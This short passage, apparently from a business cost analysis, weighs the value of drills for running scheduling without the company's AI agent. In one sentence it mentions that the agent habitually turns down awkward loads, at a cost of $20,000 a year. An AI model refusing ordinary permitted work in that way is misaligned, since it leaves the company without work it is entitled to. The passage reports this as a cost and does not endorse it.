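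Suppose each day without schedules costs the company $15,000, and the routine cuts the time people need to restore scheduling from nine days to three. The routine would then save $90,000 each time the company suddenly lost its agent and had no other AI system ready. On those figures, the routine is worth its cost if the chance of such a loss is at least about one in seven each year. A smaller chance would be enough if the drills also exposed the agent's habit of turning down awkward loads, which costs the company $20,000 a year.
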